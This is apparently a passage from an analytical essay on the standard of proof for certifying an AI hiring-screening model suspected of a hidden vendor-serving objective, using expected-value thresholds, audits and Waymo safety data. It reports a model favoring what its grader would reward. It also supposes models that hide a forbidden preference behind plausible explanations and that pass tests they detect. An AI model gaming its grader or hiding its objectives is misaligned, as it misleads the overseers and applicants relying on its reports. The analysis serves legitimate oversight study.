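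### From transparency to motive

People are opaque too, so the company can't fairly demand a complete explanation of every ranking. But the company wants to know whether the model serves the vendor's interests, and it can learn a good deal about that without understanding how the model works. It can add a coaching subscription to some applications and run them again. Explanations alone might not reveal the problem, because a model could explain every ranking in plain words and never mention the subscription, even if it affected the ranking.

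The case for an equal standard also assumes that machines lack people's motives. Zerilli and colleagues distinguish bias that belongs to a decision maker's own structure from bias that comes from bad information. They expect less of the first kind in machines, because machines have no emotions or culture of their own, but they set aside tools deliberately designed to harm a group. They respond similarly to the objection that nobody can fire or imprison an algorithm, arguing that people need threats because their motives can lead them astray, and that machines have no such motives.

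That description was fair for most decision tools in 2018, but today it assumes what the company is trying to find out. Later versions of OpenAI's o3 increasingly favored whatever they predicted their grader would reward, although nobody had intended this. The principle that the standard of proof should depend on the stakes holds without that assumption, and legal scholars have had a way to express it as a number since the 1960s.

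### What a mistake would cost

Suppose that replacing the recruiters with a sound model would bring a benefit *B*, and that replacing them with a corrupt one, meaning one with the forbidden objective, would cause a loss *L*. Keeping the recruiters counts as zero. If *p* is the probability that the model is corrupt, the expected result of certifying it is

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L*.

This is greater than zero when

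*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*).

| Loss from a corrupt model, compared with the benefit of a sound one | Highest acceptable probability of corruption | Confidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% |
| 3 times | 25% | 75% |
| 19 times | 5% | 95% |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 99.9% |

The preponderance standard belongs in the first row, where both mistakes are equally bad. The audit that lowered the chance of a hidden preference from 5 to about 2.2 percent would be enough for a company whose possible loss was at most about 45 times the benefit.

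The same formula applies to a recruiter and a model, but it can set a different standard for each. The result also depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The company keeps most of the benefit, in saved wages and quicker hiring, while applicants bear most of the loss. A company that counted only its own losses would certify too easily, which is one reason for a regulator to set the threshold or at least check the calculation.

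The most common argument for a stricter standard is that one model can affect millions of people. Zerilli and colleagues reply that a supreme court's rulings also bind a whole country, and that a wide effect raises the stakes whoever decides. The formula supports a different reply. A model that processes a hundred times as many applications can do a hundred times as much damage, but if it is sound it also saves a hundred times as much work. *B* and *L* grow together, so the threshold stays the same unless the harm grows faster than the benefit, in which case the standard becomes stricter.

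Using identical copies of a model can raise *L* without raising *B*. Suppose that one screener in twenty, human or machine, would reject a certain applicant because of an unfair preference, and that she applies to ten employers. If each employer has its own recruiter and the recruiters' preferences are independent, the chance that all ten reject her for this reason is about one in ten trillion. If all ten use the same model, the chance is one in twenty. The expected number of unfair rejections is 0.5 per ten applications in both cases, but the shared model shuts some people out everywhere. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that such systematic exclusion is what makes arbitrary algorithms objectionable. *L* rises if being shut out of ten jobs is more than ten times as bad as losing one.

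The usual answer is that a developer can also repair every copy at once, but this is an advantage only if the repair works. In June, the taxi company Waymo recalled its driverless cars and turned to a software update after more than a dozen incidents in which cars had entered closed construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*). No employer could retrain 4,000 drivers that way. But in November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

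How much harm a mistake does also depends on whether anyone can stop it or undo it. Suppose a corrupt screening model would do 19 times as much harm in a year as a sound one would do good, and that the harm builds up evenly. If the company reruns enough live applications to discover the preference within six weeks and then switches the model off, the harm is 6/52 of that, or about 2.2 times the sound model's yearly benefit. The acceptable probability of corruption then rises from 5 percent to about 31 percent. The company could also rerun the logged applications through a corrected model and call back some of the people it had wrongly rejected.

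Monitoring a model after it is installed doesn't reduce *L* when the harm happens all at once or can't be reversed. A model that sends every applicant's file to an outsider on its first day does all the damage before anyone reads the results. If a model could do something like that, the company needs to be confident in it before installing it.

A biased human alternative changes the sum in the model's favour. So far, keeping the recruiters has counted as zero, but field experiments suggest that many employers favour white names. If the recruiters' own bias does harm *H*, certification is the better choice when

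*p* < (*B* + *H*) / (*B* + *L*).

If *L* is 19 times *B* and *H* is 4 times *B*, the threshold rises from 5 to 25 percent. If the recruiters do as much harm as a corrupt model would, the company should switch however likely the model is to be corrupt.

This is the best part of the case for equality, because it includes the people harmed by the present system. But the new model may harm different people, who may not accept others' gains as a justification. The recruiters may also not be the only alternative. If the company could buy a better-tested model for slightly more, or have two recruiters read each application, it should compare the vendor's model with those options.

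### Three more reasons to treat models differently

Testing a model costs very little, and this seems to justify asking for more. Consider a company that puts the chance of corruption at 5 percent and the possible loss at 19 times the benefit. On average it gains nothing by certifying the model untested. Now suppose it can run a test that catches 80 percent of corrupt models and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. If it certifies only after a clean result, its expected gain is

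0.95 × 0.95 × *B* − 0.05 × 0.20 × 19*B* ≈ 0.71*B*.

The test is therefore worth running if it costs less than about 71 percent of the benefit. A matched-input test of a model costs far less than that, while an equally informative test of one recruiter would take thousands of fictitious applications.

The reply is that cheap testing is a reason to gather more evidence, not to demand a higher probability that the model is uncorrupted. If a 4 percent chance of corruption remains after every test worth running, and the threshold is 5 percent, the company should certify the model whether the tests cost ten dollars or a million. The price does affect what the company should infer from missing evidence, because a vendor that skipped a ten-dollar test may have feared the result.

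A second argument for a stricter standard is that the developer holds most of the evidence. Under the reasoning in *E.M.D. Sales*, this doesn't justify a stricter standard, but it may justify making the developer prove the claim, as the European Court of Justice made the employer do in *Danfoss*.

Putting the burden on the vendor doesn't help much if the vendor can choose which results to show. Suppose it commissions ten audits, each of which would catch a corrupt model 80 percent of the time, and publishes only a clean one. If the audits' misses are independent, a corrupt model has an 89 percent chance of passing at least one of the ten, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. A sound model is almost certain to pass at least one. A clean published result is then only about 1.1 times as probable for a sound model as for a corrupt one, compared with 4.75 times for a single test the company ran itself. The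 vendor should therefore have to disclose every audit it ran, including those its lawyers arranged. Even then, a vendor that built its product on another developer's model may not have the training records, and the company would have to get them from that developer.

Third, people know less about which objectives models tend to have than about what tempts recruiters, so a company may be as cautious about a model as it would be about an untried medicine. One objection is that ignorance isn't evidence of guilt. An employer would be treating an applicant unfairly, and probably illegally, if he demanded extra proof of her honesty because he had never met anyone from her country. But the law protects her because she is a person with a claim to be judged on her own conduct, and a model has no such claim under discrimination law.

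How much the ignorance matters depends on the stakes. Suppose the company can't decide whether the initial chance of corruption is 1 percent or 20 percent. After a clean result with a likelihood ratio of 4.75, the first figure falls to about 0.2 percent and the second to about 5 percent. If the loss would be ten times the benefit, the company can certify the model when the chance of corruption is below about 9 percent, so it can certify on either assumption. If the loss would be 999 times the benefit, it can't certify on either. The choice of starting figure changes the decision only for losses in between. Disagreement about that figure should also shrink as people audit more models and publish what they find, so a stricter requirement based on ignorance should have an expiry date.

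### Can statistics alone justify a certificate?

The threshold treats proof as a matter of probability, and many philosophers of law doubt that it is. Judith Jarvis Thomson discussed a version of this case in 1986. A taxi forces a driver off the road at night. Red Cab owns six out of ten taxis in the town, and another company owns the rest. The probability that a Red Cab taxi was responsible is therefore 60 percent, which satisfies the preponderance standard, but most people think it would be wrong to make Red Cab pay. They would be more comfortable relying on a witness who said she saw a red taxi, even if she was right only 60 percent of the time.

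Thomson thinks the difference is that the taxi's colour would have caused the witness to report it, while Red Cab's market share has no such connection with the accident. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher gave a related account in 2012. They call evidence *sensitive* if it would probably have been different had the claim been false. If the other company's taxi had caused the crash, the witness would probably have reported a different colour, but Red Cab would still have owned six taxis out of ten. They argue that courts should care about sensitivity because of incentives. A company that will have to pay because of its market share, however well its drivers behave, has less reason to train them.

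The puzzle partly explains the unease about using industry averages to grade Disney, or statewide Georgia figures to judge one jury. Certification is different because it doesn't involve blaming anyone. Airlines replace parts after a set number of flights because parts of that age often fail, and nobody complains that the airline has misjudged a particular bolt. Similarly, if the company rejects a model because 10 percent of similar models have turned out to be corrupt, it isn't accusing the vendor of cheating. Thomson's objection to holding someone liable on a bare probability therefore has little force against the company's decision.

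The argument about incentives still holds, however. Suppose everyone knows that 97 percent of screening models are sound, and a model qualifies if its chance of being corrupt is below 5 percent. Every vendor would then qualify without testing, including one that had built in a bonus for its subscribers. Vendors would gain nothing by being careful, and the share of sound models would probably fall. A certificate should therefore require evidence about the particular model that would probably have been different if the model were corrupt. Like the market share in Thomson's case, a test that the model detects does not meet this requirement, because a corrupt model would have passed it too.

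The old objection to deciding a particular case on a general probability applies in full when someone uses a certificate for another purpose. If the company announced that the vendor had rigged its model, it would be accusing the vendor, and a high base rate would be poor grounds for that. The objection also applies if an applicant sues after the model rejects her and the company answers that an auditor found the model 95 percent likely to be sound. That finding would be relevant, but if it settled the case, she would lose because of a general probability about the model, even though her lawyers might be able to rerun her application and show how the model handled it.

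### Judging by results alone

A different approach, seen with driverless cars, is to compare a system's results with people's without considering its objectives. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82 percent fewer, or about 841 fewer crashes over the same distance.

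To make the comparison fair, the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) matched Waymo's record with human driving in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate upwards because people don't report about a third of injury crashes, though it acknowledges that the true share may vary from city to city.

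An outside study, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), points the same way. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, and counts only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers. The researchers could not calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors, because companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage.

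There is little need to know what objective driving software pursues when judging it on injuries, because an injury shows up in the figures whatever caused it. The figures also come from ordinary driving, so there is no separate test during which the software could behave better. The law treats human drivers the same way, since a licence examiner checks their skill and knowledge but not their motives.

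A record of this kind is no guide to conditions it doesn't cover. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. In November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after repeated incidents in construction zones. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that regulators called the cars an "imminent hazard". Waymo, which had reported no injuries from these incidents, paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The regulators didn't have to dispute the crash record on city streets, because it provided very little evidence of how the cars would behave at a closed freeway lane.

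Results also show only the harms that somebody measures. If a taxi operator's software chose slightly longer routes past shops that paid the operator, or sent cars more slowly to poorer neighbourhoods, the crash rate would be just as good. The hidden bonus for coaching subscribers is a similar harm. A screening model might choose better workers than the recruiters did and please the company for years, while subscribers got interviews ahead of better applicants, who never found out why.

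Good overall results don't excuse a decision made for a motive the law forbids. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state had used a written test that Black employees failed more often than white ones, then promoted a larger share of the Black candidates than of the white ones. The Supreme Court held that the final promotion rates didn't excuse the test, because Title VII protects each individual and not only the group. *Teal* was a disparate impact case, but its reasoning applies at least as strongly to disparate treatment. If a model rejected an applicant because of her ethnicity, she could sue even if it hired better people than the recruiters had, and more of them from minorities.
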